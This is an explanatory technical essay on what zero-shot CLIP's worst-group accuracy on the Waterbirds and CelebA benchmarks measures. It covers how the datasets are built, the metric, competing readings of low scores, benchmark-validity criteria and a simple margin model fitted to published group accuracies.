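# What zero-shot worst-group accuracy measures when CLIP never saw the biased training split

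## How Waterbirds, CelebA and zero-shot CLIP work

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are features that went along with the label in training but do not define it. A network whose training photographs show cows mostly on pasture may treat grass as evidence of a cow and miss a cow on a beach. Ordinary test photographs hide this fault because they also show cows on pasture. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks in which they know the shortcut in advance and can test for it. Two of the most common are Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the scenery behind a bird, and CelebA, where the classifier judges a person's hair colour and the shortcut is the person's gender.

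Researchers first used both benchmarks to test models trained on the benchmark's own images. They now also use them to test CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that can classify images given only the class names. In both uses, the main metric is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of images the classifier gets wrong most often. *SAGE* (2025), which proposes a way to choose the texts that CLIP compares with an image, uses worst-group accuracy as its primary measure of robustness and cites the 2019 work on trained networks as the source of the metric.

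### How Waterbirds is made

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds from two older collections. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of photographs with a species label for each bird and a mask marking its pixels. The backgrounds come from Places, a database of scene photographs.

The team first sorted the species into two classes. The waterbirds were albatrosses, gulls, pelicans, puffins, terns and other seabirds, along with mallards, grebes, mergansers and a few others. All remaining species were landbirds. The team then cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a new background. Water backgrounds showed an ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds showed a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. The pasting leaves flaws in some images, but it lets the experimenter control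 which birds appear on which backgrounds.

Sagawa and colleagues used that control to produce a biased training split, in which the label and the shortcut feature are correlated: 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. A group is all the images that share one label and one value of the shortcut feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *ExMap* (2024), which proposes a method for making trained classifiers rely less on shortcuts, lists the group sizes.

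| Waterbirds group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 |

The mismatched groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, break the benchmark's correlation between bird and background. They make up 240 of the 4,795 training images, so a classifier that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land would get 95% of the training split right.

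On the test split, the same classifier would get exactly half right, because Sagawa and colleagues divided each class evenly between the two backgrounds there, though landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by about 3.5 to one. They balanced the backgrounds because CUB is small, and a test split with the training proportions would have held only about 64 waterbirds on land, too few for a good estimate. They balanced the validation split, which researchers use to tune their settings, in the same way. They also warned that a balanced validation set may not be available, and that tuning for the worst group would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed one.

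### CelebA

*SegDebias* (2025), which presents a method for reducing bias in CLIP, describes CelebA as a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label and male as the shortcut feature, and kept the official training, validation and test split. The photographs already contained the correlation between these two attributes, so it did not have to be created by pasting images together.

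| CelebA group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 180 |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,962 |

The correlation is usually stated as the share of images labeled "blond" that show women, which *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) gives as 94%. The correlation is much weaker in the other direction. People without blond hair divide almost evenly between women and men, and only 24% of the women in the training split are blond. Gender therefore works differently from the background in Waterbirds. A classifier given only a person's gender would do best to answer "not blond" for everybody, which is right for 85% of the training images. Gender can change the answer in a doubtful case, but it is not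 enough to classify hair color by itself, and blond men are the only group that clearly breaks the pattern.

The test split keeps these natural proportions. Blond men make up 180 of its 19,962 images, less than 1%. Sagawa and colleagues could not rebalance it as they had Waterbirds, because they could not generate more images of the rare group. When blond men are the worst group, CelebA's worst-group accuracy is computed from only those 180 images. If a classifier's true accuracy on blond men were 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 points for the 642 waterbirds on land. *HSFM* (2026), a recent training method, still uses the 180 men and adds a reduced version of CelebA with 100 test images from each group. That version removes the imbalance between groups but increases the margin to about 10 points.

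### Worst-group accuracy and the original inference

Let n(g) be the number of test images in group g, and c(g) the number of those that the classifier labels correctly. Then

A(g) = c(g) / n(g)

worst-group accuracy = the smallest A(g) over all groups g

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same quantity as an error, defined as the maximum, over the groups, of the probability that the predicted label differs from the true one. Worst-group accuracy is one minus that maximum. The worst group depends on the classifier, so two classifiers can have different worst groups on the same test split. For a network trained on Waterbirds, the worst group tends to be waterbirds on land, which has the fewest training images. Some papers use "smallest group" and "worst group" as synonyms, although the smallest group is not always the worst.

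Papers usually print an average beside the worst-group figure, and on Waterbirds that average is often not the plain share of test images classified correctly. Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy on each group and then weight it by the group's share of the training split:

average accuracy = the sum of w(g) × A(g) over all groups g

Here w(g) is group g's share of the training split. Waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of this average, although they make up 11% of the test images. A classifier that scores 95% on the other three groups and 40% on waterbirds on land has a weighted average of 94.4%, but it gets only 88.9% of the test images right. The weighting therefore widens the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. It makes sense for a network trained on the split because, as Izmailov and colleagues explain, the average then estimates how well the network does on data like its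 training data.

Experimenters infer from a low worst-group score that a model has learned a shortcut. They train the model on data containing a correlation that they created or counted, then test it on groups where the correlation doesn't hold. Sagawa and colleagues expected a model that had learned the correlation to do poorly on those groups, and so to have a low worst-group score.

Their results matched the expectation. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the usual way until it classified essentially every training image correctly. On the test split, the Waterbirds network had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The CelebA figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The Waterbirds network classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly, but what it learned from them did not carry over to new images of waterbirds on land.

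Two further results suggest that these networks' errors on the mismatched images are not mainly due to the images being hard to classify. Sagawa and colleagues trained the network to minimise its loss on the worst group instead of its average loss, and added a strong penalty on large weights to stop it from memorising the training images. The same architecture then reached 84.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 86.7% on that of CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network, using held-out images with equal numbers from every group. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 69% to 91% on Waterbirds and from 44% to 89% on CelebA. The earlier layers already carried enough information to recognise the bird or the hair colour, and the errors came largely from how the last layer, fitted to the biased split, had weighted that information.

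Even for networks trained on the biased split, worst-group accuracy depends on more than the strength of the correlation. With the same 95% correlation and the same ResNet-50 architecture, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% from ordinary training under standard settings, 21.3% with the strong penalty on weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. The ordinarily trained baseline in *ExMap* scores 76.8%. Pham and colleagues found that going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer ResNet cut worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18% when the networks were pretrained on other images, but larger networks trained from scratch did no better than smaller ones. Training settings and pretraining therefore both affect the score, but all of these networks learned from the biased split, so it is reasonable to suspect that the split contributed to the errors in each case.

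### How CLIP classifies an image without training on the task

CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a text encoder turns text into an embedding of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes training both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

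The training is contrastive, meaning it compares true pairs of images and captions with false ones. Each step takes a batch of N images and their N captions, such as the paper's example of a dog captioned "Pepper the aussie pup". The encoders turn all of these into embeddings, and the similarities of every image to every caption fill an N × N grid. The N entries on the diagonal are for the true pairs, and the rest are for images paired with another image's caption. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities on the diagonal and lower the others, and repeats this with the next batch.

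CLIP's encoders learn to represent whatever helps match images with captions, which can include scenery, without anyone defining a "waterbird" class. If texts about gulls tend to accompany pictures of the sea, the sea is evidence that a caption about a gull belongs to an image. A pretraining correlation is an association of this kind in the web data, either between things or between things and words.

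To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher represents each class with a text called a class prompt. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations* (Dai and Joshi, 2024) uses "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird" for Waterbirds. Suppose CLIP has to classify an image of a puffin that Sagawa and colleagues' procedure has pasted onto a bamboo forest. It does so in four steps.

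1. The text encoder turns the two prompts into embeddings, t(land) and t(water). This needs doing only once for the whole benchmark.
2. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding, u.
3. The computer scales all three embeddings to length one. The dot product of two embeddings (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) is then the cosine of the angle between them, and a larger value means that they are closer.
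4. It computes u · t(land) and u · t(water) and gives the image the class with the larger value.

This is a zero-shot classifier: it gives each image the class whose text embedding is closest, with no training on the task.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this invented example uses three to keep the arithmetic short. Let t(water) = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and t(land) = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and let the puffin's embedding be u = (0.8, 0.36, 0.48). The similarity to the waterbird prompt is 0.48 + 0.288 = 0.768, and the similarity to the landbird prompt is 0.48 + 0.384 = 0.864, so the classifier wrongly picks "landbird". The margin, which is the image's similarity to one class prompt minus its similarity to the other, is 0.768 − 0.864 = −0.096. Only the margin's sign affects accuracy, so a narrow miss lowers the score as much as a wide one.

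The margin can also be written in another way:

margin = u · t(water) − u · t(land) = u · (t(water) − t(land)) = u · w

The vector w is the difference between the two text embeddings, here (0, 0.8, −0.8), and is the same for every image. Each entry of w sets how much the corresponding entry of the image embedding counts for or against "waterbird". The first entry of w is zero because the two text embeddings have the same value there, so what the prompts have in common doesn't affect the decision. The result is a linear classifier, like the last layer of a ResNet, except that its weights come from two short texts instead of labelled images. It also has no constant term to shift the boundary between the classes, which lies where the margin is zero even if that is a poor place to divide the actual images.

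Zhang and Ré, in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, write this classifier in matrix form. The scaled class embeddings are the columns of a matrix Ŵ, and the class scores are Ŵᵀû / τ, where û is the scaled image embedding and τ is a positive constant called the temperature. Dividing by τ does not change which class has the higher score. For comparison, they also train a linear probe, a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, whose scores are Wᵀu. They fit W to the labels of the benchmark's training split. The two classifiers can use the same image embeddings and differ only in where their weights come from. On Waterbirds, with one version of CLIP, the trained probe had lower worst-group accuracy than the zero-shot classifier.

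The classifier's weights come from the prompts, so its predictions depend on their wording. Replacing "a photo of a waterbird" with another phrase changes t(water) and therefore w, which may change the label of any image near the boundary. Zhang and Ré tried several templates around the class names. In zero-shot CLIP, only the prompt wording defines the classes, whereas a trained network learns them from thousands of labelled examples, in which albatrosses and mallards share a label.

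### What is missing when CLIP takes the test

Zero-shot CLIP is tested on the same images as a trained ResNet, and the background is just as uninformative about the bird there. But Sagawa and colleagues' inference also requires the model to have learned from the biased split, and zero-shot CLIP did not. Neither of its encoders was fitted to the 4,795 training images, and w comes from the prompts alone. Zhang and Ré acknowledge this in their experimental setup, writing that CLIP and similar large pretrained models "are not trained on the training data".

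Suppose Sagawa and colleagues had put half of the training waterbirds on land, or none of them, and had left the test split alone. A ResNet trained on the new split would be a different classifier, perhaps with a very different worst-group accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP, with the same prompts, would classify each of the 5,794 test images as before. The 95% correlation in the training split can therefore help explain the ResNet's errors, but not zero-shot CLIP's.

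Descriptions of the benchmark written for trained methods have nevertheless carried over to zero-shot evaluation. *SegDebias* introduces Waterbirds as a zero-shot test by saying that waterbirds on land make up only 2% of the training set (56 out of 4,795 is nearer 1.2%). *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compares zero-shot and trained methods in one table, with separate columns for versions of Waterbirds with 95% and 100% correlation. A trained method learns from different images in each version, but plain zero-shot CLIP with fixed prompts is the same classifier in both columns, so any difference between its scores has to come from the test images. The weighted average has a similar problem when applied to CLIP, because it weights the groups by their shares of the benchmark's training set, which has no special connection with CLIP's own training data.

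The claim that CLIP never saw the split is an assumption, because its web data may include some of the photographs used to make the benchmarks. If CLIP mistakes a puffin in a forest for a landbird because of the trees, it most likely learned this from a correlation in its pretraining data. The group sizes in Waterbirds do not show how strong that correlation is, or even its direction.

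## What researchers infer from a low zero-shot score

Zero-shot CLIP usually does badly on the worst group of Waterbirds. The table shows its uncorrected scores from *SAGE* and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025), two papers that propose ways to raise them. The second paper presents TIE, which shifts image embeddings to cancel the background's effect. RN-50 is a version of CLIP with a ResNet image encoder, while ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14 use vision transformers.

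| CLIP version | Worst group, *SAGE* | Average, *SAGE* | Worst group, Lu and colleagues | Average, Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN-50 | 41.0% | 88.7% | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 80.4% | 41.4% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 88.6% | 31.9% | 83.7% |

The two papers differ by 14 points on the worst group for ViT-B/32, but every worst-group figure is below the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached after training on the biased split. If researchers interpreted these scores as they do for trained networks, they would infer that CLIP relies on the background even more than a network that had learned from a 95% correlation. Few researchers would say this. Some conclude that CLIP learned the same shortcut from the web, others conclude only that it works less well for certain groups, and others conclude that the benchmark tests for the wrong shortcuts.

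### CLIP learned the shortcut from the web

Papers that propose corrections usually interpret a low score this way, but they differ on where the correlation is. *SAGE* places it in the pretraining data, where landbirds and land backgrounds may often occur together. CLIP did at least learn from that data, but *SAGE* supports the claim by citing two earlier papers by the same group on training robust classifiers, and the team did not count any web images.

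*SAGE* also includes a theorem that a biased CLIP will favour the wrong class. The theorem assumes the bias, namely that nearly every image matching "a photo of a landbird" also has the land background. Its proof also assumes that the probability of the correct class is close to zero. The theorem therefore describes what such a bias would do, but cannot show that CLIP has one.

In the caption to a figure about zero-shot predictions, Lu and colleagues refer to a correlation between waterbirds and water "in the Waterbirds dataset". Taken literally, this is the correlation in the training split, which CLIP never saw. But their mathematical model does not depend on it. The model represents an image by one number for the background, one for the bird and some noise, and it gives all four groups equal weight, so bird and background are uncorrelated. Errors arise because the class prompts give weight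 to the background number. Lu and colleagues take that weight as given, so their analysis would be the same wherever the weight came from.

A third paper, *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses group sizes in the benchmark to explain the geometry of CLIP's embeddings. It proposes rescaling CLIP's similarity scores according to how densely each group's embeddings cluster. The paper starts from an earlier finding that CLIP places frequent concepts near the centre of its embeddings and rare ones further out. Its example is that the Waterbirds dataset has many more images of waterbirds on water than on land. But CLIP did not train on those images, so the explanation would work only if the web data it did train on had a similar imbalance.

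Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' own measurement is more informative. For each group, they computed the distance from the group's average embedding to the embedding of "a photo of a waterbird", scaled by how widely the group's images scatter. With ViT-L/14, landbirds on water were closer to this prompt than waterbirds on land were. This is evidence about CLIP itself, and it is consistent with the background having an influence. It does not establish how CLIP classifies these images, because the label also depends on the landbird prompt, and the scaling makes a widely scattered group look closer.

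None of the three papers measured how often birds and backgrounds occur together in web data. Better evidence for a web shortcut comes from elsewhere. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, found large differences in accuracy between Waterbirds groups of the same class. They also used GradCAM, which marks the image regions behind a prediction, and showed cases where those regions missed the bird. They then tested CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that, unlike Waterbirds images, are not composites. Its accuracy on baby pacifiers varied by 62.1% depending on whether a baby was present, and on can openers by 45.2% depending on whether a can was present. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the natural co-occurrence of the objects, which is plausible, since babies and pacifiers appear together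 in ordinary photographs.

Theoretical work also suggests that CLIP's training would pick up such a correlation. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified CLIP with two linear encoders. In their training data, one feature defines the object and another represents the background, which agrees with the label in nearly every pair. If the background signal is strong enough, the resulting zero-shot classifier makes many errors where background and label disagree and few where they agree. They also fine-tuned real CLIP models on images in which object and background colour were artificially correlated. CLIP's contrastive training did not make the models meaningfully more robust to this correlation than ordinary supervised training did.

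If web photographs show landbirds on land often enough, CLIP probably learned to associate the two. Researchers still need evidence that the photographs do show this, and that this association causes the errors on Waterbirds. CLIP could make the same errors by associating the word "waterbird" with pictures of water, even if few captions on the web used the word for a bird.

*SpurLens* (2025), a study of language models that accept images, notes that Waterbirds was designed for a training setup and that models may err because the pictures are synthetic, but it still draws the usual conclusion. The study asked several such models whether an image contained a waterbird, found gaps between backgrounds, and took them as "a clear indicator of residual spurious correlations". The inference has some merit because pasting birds onto backgrounds affects all four groups, so it can explain a gap only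 if it does more damage in some groups than in others. The study did not test whether it does.

### CLIP performs unequally, whatever the cause

A more modest interpretation is that worst-group accuracy only describes how often CLIP labels images correctly in the group where it does worst. Researchers imply this more often than they argue for it. *SegDebias*, for instance, refers to performance disparities between subgroups of CelebA, although it also attributes them to CLIP's use of gendered facial features.

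An auditor may need to know only that accuracy differs between groups. Suppose a photo archive uses CLIP to tag hair colour, and the tags are wrong far more often for blond men than for blond women. The men get worse service whether the cause is the web data, the prompts or a badly placed decision boundary, and an auditor can hold the archive to a standard of equal accuracy without knowing the cause.

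*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) uses this approach to estimate how CLIP would perform, without further training, in applications that assist blind and low-vision people. The researchers compared CLIP's accuracy across datasets by drawing classification tasks from each with the same number of classes and the same number of test images per class, so that a dataset would not look harder just because it had more classes.

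Synthetic groups make such an audit much less useful. Few people need to classify pictures of albatrosses pasted onto bamboo forests, and CLIP's accuracy on them is not an estimate of its accuracy on real photographs of mallards in a wood. Those photographs would differ in lighting, pose and scale, and would have no cut edges.

The Waterbirds labels are not entirely reliable, because some of the background photographs already contain birds. If a landbird is pasted onto a lake with ducks on it, "waterbird" is a defensible answer, but the benchmark counts it as an error. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) regenerated the dataset without those backgrounds.

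CelebA is better suited to an audit because it contains real photographs of real people, though they are celebrities and only 180 of the test images show blond men. But an auditor who wants to recommend a remedy or predict whether the disparity will persist under new prompts needs to know the cause.

### The benchmark tests for the wrong shortcuts

Wang and colleagues argue that most existing benchmarks are "unsuitable for CLIP". Researchers designed them around models trained on ImageNet, so they contain the shortcuts those models learn. CLIP was trained on different data and may have learned different shortcuts. Some of the test images may also have been in its training data, which would make CLIP look more robust than it is.

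Wang and colleagues mainly challenge the early optimism about CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reported that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on altered versions of the task by up to 75%, compared with ImageNet-trained models. Wang and colleagues found the reverse on CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds chosen based on CLIP's failures. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 lost 23.5 points on the uncommon backgrounds, while an ImageNet-trained network of the same architecture lost 15.5. However, this way of choosing images tilts the comparison against CLIP.

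Other results also suggest that CLIP's weaknesses differ from those of other models. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy many models lost on each class when the features that usually accompany it were absent. The losses were fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69, but zero-shot CLIP's agreed least with the rest. *From What to How* (2025) reports more than 220 failure cases in CLIP, involving visual shortcuts, ambiguous class names such as "crane", compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", and writing in the image. CLIP resisted shortcuts better than linear classifiers trained on its image embeddings did, but handled ambiguity and writing much worse.

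The argument does not apply directly to Waterbirds, which was not built from the failures of ImageNet models. The underlying worry still applies, because Sagawa and colleagues did not choose the dataset's correlation for how common it is on the web. A CLIP model that did well on Waterbirds could still depend on shortcuts that the dataset does not test. This is mainly a reason to distrust high scores, and it does not explain low ones.

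Accuracy can also drop on a better-chosen benchmark for reasons other than the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid one region of an image at a time from CLIP's encoder, recorded how far the similarity to the predicted class fell, and checked whether the regions that mattered lay on the animal or behind it. On CounterAnimal, CLIP got 32.1% of the images with common backgrounds wrong and 46.6% of those with uncommon ones. The background caused only 6.23% and 7.26% of these errors, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all images in each set, so it accounts for about 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the two sets. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise concludes that background cues alone cannot explain the CounterAnimal gaps.

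These percentages may understate the background's role, since the method assigns each error to one cause, and a background that contributes little can still change the outcome of a close decision. They also come from a task with 1,000 classes, whereas Waterbirds has only two, so mistaking one gull for another does not count as an error there.

### Conditions for a valid benchmark

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked when a benchmark is fit to compare methods against shortcuts at all. (A spurious correlation is one that a model can exploit as a shortcut.) They began with published results that contradicted each other. Methods that scored well on Waterbirds did only somewhat better than others on CelebA, and tended to do worse on NICO++, another image benchmark. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.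 They proposed three conditions:

1. *ERM Failure.* Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, is ordinary training to minimise average error. A model trained this way should have unequal accuracies across the benchmark's groups.
2. *Discriminative Power.* Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. *Convergent Validity.* The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks about which methods are best, and disagree with dissimilar ones.

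The last condition requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train the same network twice, once in the ordinary way and once with rare groups weighted more heavily, and compare how well the two predict the labels of the worst test group:

K = log [ P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model) ]

A high K means that the correlation makes the task much harder for an ordinarily trained model. Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA raised K, and adding noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds lowered it. Convergent validity is the rate at which agreement between benchmarks declines as the difference between their K values grows.

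| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations. Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three conditions. ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, meets none, and MultiNLI, a test of reasoning about sentences, lacks convergent validity. Bell and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in MultiNLI, because its makers built it for another purpose. Although CelebA meets the conditions, they reject it on ethical grounds, because its binary gender labels, assigned by outside annotators, reinforce views that can harm people who do not fit the labels.

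Waterbirds was rated a good benchmark based on networks trained on its biased split, so that rating does not automatically extend to zero-shot CLIP. The ERM Failure condition is much less informative for CLIP because any cause of unequal accuracy between groups would satisfy it. CLIP's accuracies do differ between groups, but that alone doesn't identify the cause.

Discriminative Power is easy to apply to zero-shot scores. In Lu and colleagues' results for ViT-L/14, eight zero-shot methods range from 10.4% to 78.8% on the worst group of Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. That is nearly four times the spread that Bell and colleagues found among trained methods. This spread shows that the score can distinguish between methods, but not that higher-scoring methods rely less on the background.

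Convergent Validity still makes sense as an idea, but K is not available because a reweighted version of CLIP would have to be trained on web data with every image labelled by group, and no such labels exist for CLIP's 400 million pairs. Researchers can still check whether the same zero-shot methods do well on Waterbirds and CelebA. Across eight methods, the correlation between worst-group accuracies on the two benchmarks is 0.83 with ViT-L/14, 0.60 with ViT-B/32 and −0.05 with RN-50. The agreement evidently depends on the image encoder, although eight methods is a small sample and two of them are variants of TIE. Without K or a substitute for it, researchers cannot say how closely the two benchmarks ought to agree.

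## What the score responds to, worked out from a simple model

Two zero-shot classifiers can have the same low worst-group accuracy for different reasons. One's predictions may depend strongly on the background, while the other's may hardly depend on it but label too many birds "landbird" on any background. A simple model of the margin (here, similarity to the waterbird prompt minus similarity to the landbird prompt) can separate these two effects and roughly estimate how much each contributes to published scores.

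### The margin as a sum of four parts

Suppose that an image's margin is a sum:

margin = decision offset + bird effect + background effect + noise

The decision offset, d, is a constant lean towards one class. The bird effect, b, is how far the margin rises when a waterbird replaces a landbird on the same kind of background. The background effect, g, is how far it rises when water replaces land behind the same kind of bird. Noise covers everything else that differs between images, such as species, pose and lighting. The model assumes the noise is normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups.

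Only the sign of the margin affects the label, so the margin can be measured in standard deviations of the noise. A background effect of 1.2 then means that changing the background moves the margin by 1.2 standard deviations. For convenience, both effects are centered on zero, so a waterbird adds b/2 to the margin and a landbird subtracts b/2. Water and land backgrounds likewise add and subtract half the background effect.

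The classifier labels an image "waterbird" when the margin is above zero. In a group with average margin z, it gives this label to a share Φ(z) of the images, where Φ(z) is the part of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For example, Φ(−1) is 16%, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. Accuracy is therefore Φ(z) for a waterbird group and 1 − Φ(z), which equals Φ(−z), for a landbird group.

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy |
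|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | d − b/2 − g/2 | Φ(b/2 + g/2 − d) |
| Landbird on water | d − b/2 + g/2 | Φ(b/2 − g/2 − d) |
| Waterbird on land | d + b/2 − g/2 | Φ(b/2 − g/2 + d) |
| Waterbird on water | d + b/2 + g/2 | Φ(b/2 + g/2 + d) |

As long as water pushes the margin towards "waterbird", the worst group is one of the two mismatched groups, and the sign of the offset determines which. A lean towards "waterbird" makes it landbirds on water, and a lean towards "landbird" makes it waterbirds on land. Both cases fit in one formula:

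worst-group accuracy = Φ( (b − g)/2 − |d| )

The score therefore falls when the background effect grows, when the bird effect shrinks, or when the offset moves away from zero in either direction. An offset lowers the score as much as a background effect twice its size.

Lu and colleagues derive each group's accuracy from normally distributed embeddings in the same way. In the data model they then use, the bird number and the background number each average +1 or −1, and the classifier has no constant term. That makes the offset zero, so plain CLIP would be equally accurate on both mismatched groups. Real scores often differ a good deal between the two, so the offset needs its own term.

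### Changing only the offset

The table keeps the bird effect at 2 and the background effect at 1, and changes nothing except the offset.

| Offset | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| +0.5 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| +1 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 93.3% | 99.4% |

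Worst-group accuracy ranges from 69% down to 31%, even though the background has the same influence in every row. The score is 50% at both −0.5 and +0.5, but the worst group changes from waterbirds on land to landbirds on water. Someone who saw only the worst group might conclude that the first classifier performs poorly on forest backgrounds and the second on lake backgrounds.

The score can be low without a background effect. With a bird effect of 2, an offset of 1 and no background effect, the classifier gets 50% of landbirds and 98% of waterbirds right on either background. Its worst-group accuracy is 50%, the same as that of a classifier with no offset and a background effect of 2. The four group accuracies would distinguish the two classifiers, because the first does equally badly on both groups of landbirds.

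Comparing the two groups of one class therefore gives better evidence of a background effect than the worst score does. But the difference in accuracy does not measure the effect's size, because it also depends on the offset. In the last row of the table, changing the background lowers accuracy by 38 points for landbirds and 6 for waterbirds, though it moves both margins equally. This happens because a small shift carries more images across the boundary near the middle of the normal curve than in the tail. Converting each group's accuracy back to a z-value removes this distortion if the curve is normal.

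### Four CLIP models on Waterbirds

To apply the model, one needs the accuracy on all four groups, which many papers leave out. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, print them for four CLIP models before and after a correction of their own. These are not OpenAI's models but open versions trained on LAION-2B, a collection of more than 2.3 billion image-text pairs from the web. ViT-B/16 divides the image into smaller patches than ViT-B/32 does, and ViT-H/14 is larger than ViT-L/14. For each class the team used 80 prompt templates. The uncorrected accuracies are:

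| CLIP model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 88.47% | 34.55% | 59.03% | 94.39% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.57% | 63.81% | 50.93% | 85.98% |
| ViT-L/14 | 95.30% | 52.51% | 71.03% | 92.52% |
| ViT-H/14 | 96.27% | 71.65% | 41.28% | 68.85% |

The paper's averages confirm that the columns are in this order. Weighting the first two by 2,255 images each and the last two by 642 reproduces all four averages to within 0.01 points. (Another table in the paper gives ViT-B/16 a score of 59.03% on waterbirds on land, which is ViT-B/32's figure. Only 50.93% agrees with the average.)

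The worst group is landbirds on water for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and waterbirds on land for ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14. ViT-B/32 gets 88.47% of landbirds right on land and 34.55% on water. That difference is better evidence that CLIP relies on background cues than the 34.55% alone, which Peng and colleagues consider confirmation.

The following calculation uses ViT-H/14 as its example and does not come from the paper. The model labels 3.73% of landbirds on land "waterbird", which corresponds to a z-value of −1.78. The shares for the other groups are 28.35% for landbirds on water (z = −0.57), 41.28% for waterbirds on land (z = −0.22) and 68.85% for waterbirds on water (z = 0.49). Water raises the margin by 1.21 for landbirds and 0.71 for waterbirds, so the average background effect is 0.96. Comparing waterbirds with landbirds on each background gives an average bird effect of 1.31. The offset is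 the mean of the four z-values, −0.52. The same steps give the values for the other models.

| CLIP model | Offset | Bird effect | Background effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | +0.25 | 1.31 | 1.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.24 | 1.58 | 1.20 |
| ViT-L/14 | +0.06 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| ViT-H/14 | −0.52 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

ViT-H/14 has the smallest background effect of the four models but the second-lowest worst-group accuracy. The estimates suggest that it relies on the background less than ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 do, whereas ranking the models by score would suggest the reverse. Its score is low partly because its offset strongly favours "landbird" and because it separates the birds themselves no better than ViT-B/32 does. The sign of the offset also explains the alternation, since it is positive for the two models that do worst on landbirds and negative for the other two.

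Because all effects are measured against the noise, a model whose margins vary more for other reasons would appear to have a smaller background effect. Dividing the background effect by the bird effect cancels the noise. The resulting ratio is 1.13 for ViT-B/32, 0.76 for ViT-B/16, 0.67 for ViT-L/14 and 0.73 for ViT-H/14. By this measure, ViT-L/14 depends least on the background, and ViT-H/14 is close to ViT-B/16, although ViT-B/16 scores almost 10 points higher. ViT-B/32 does worst on both measures, and it is the only model for which the background moves the margin more than the bird does.

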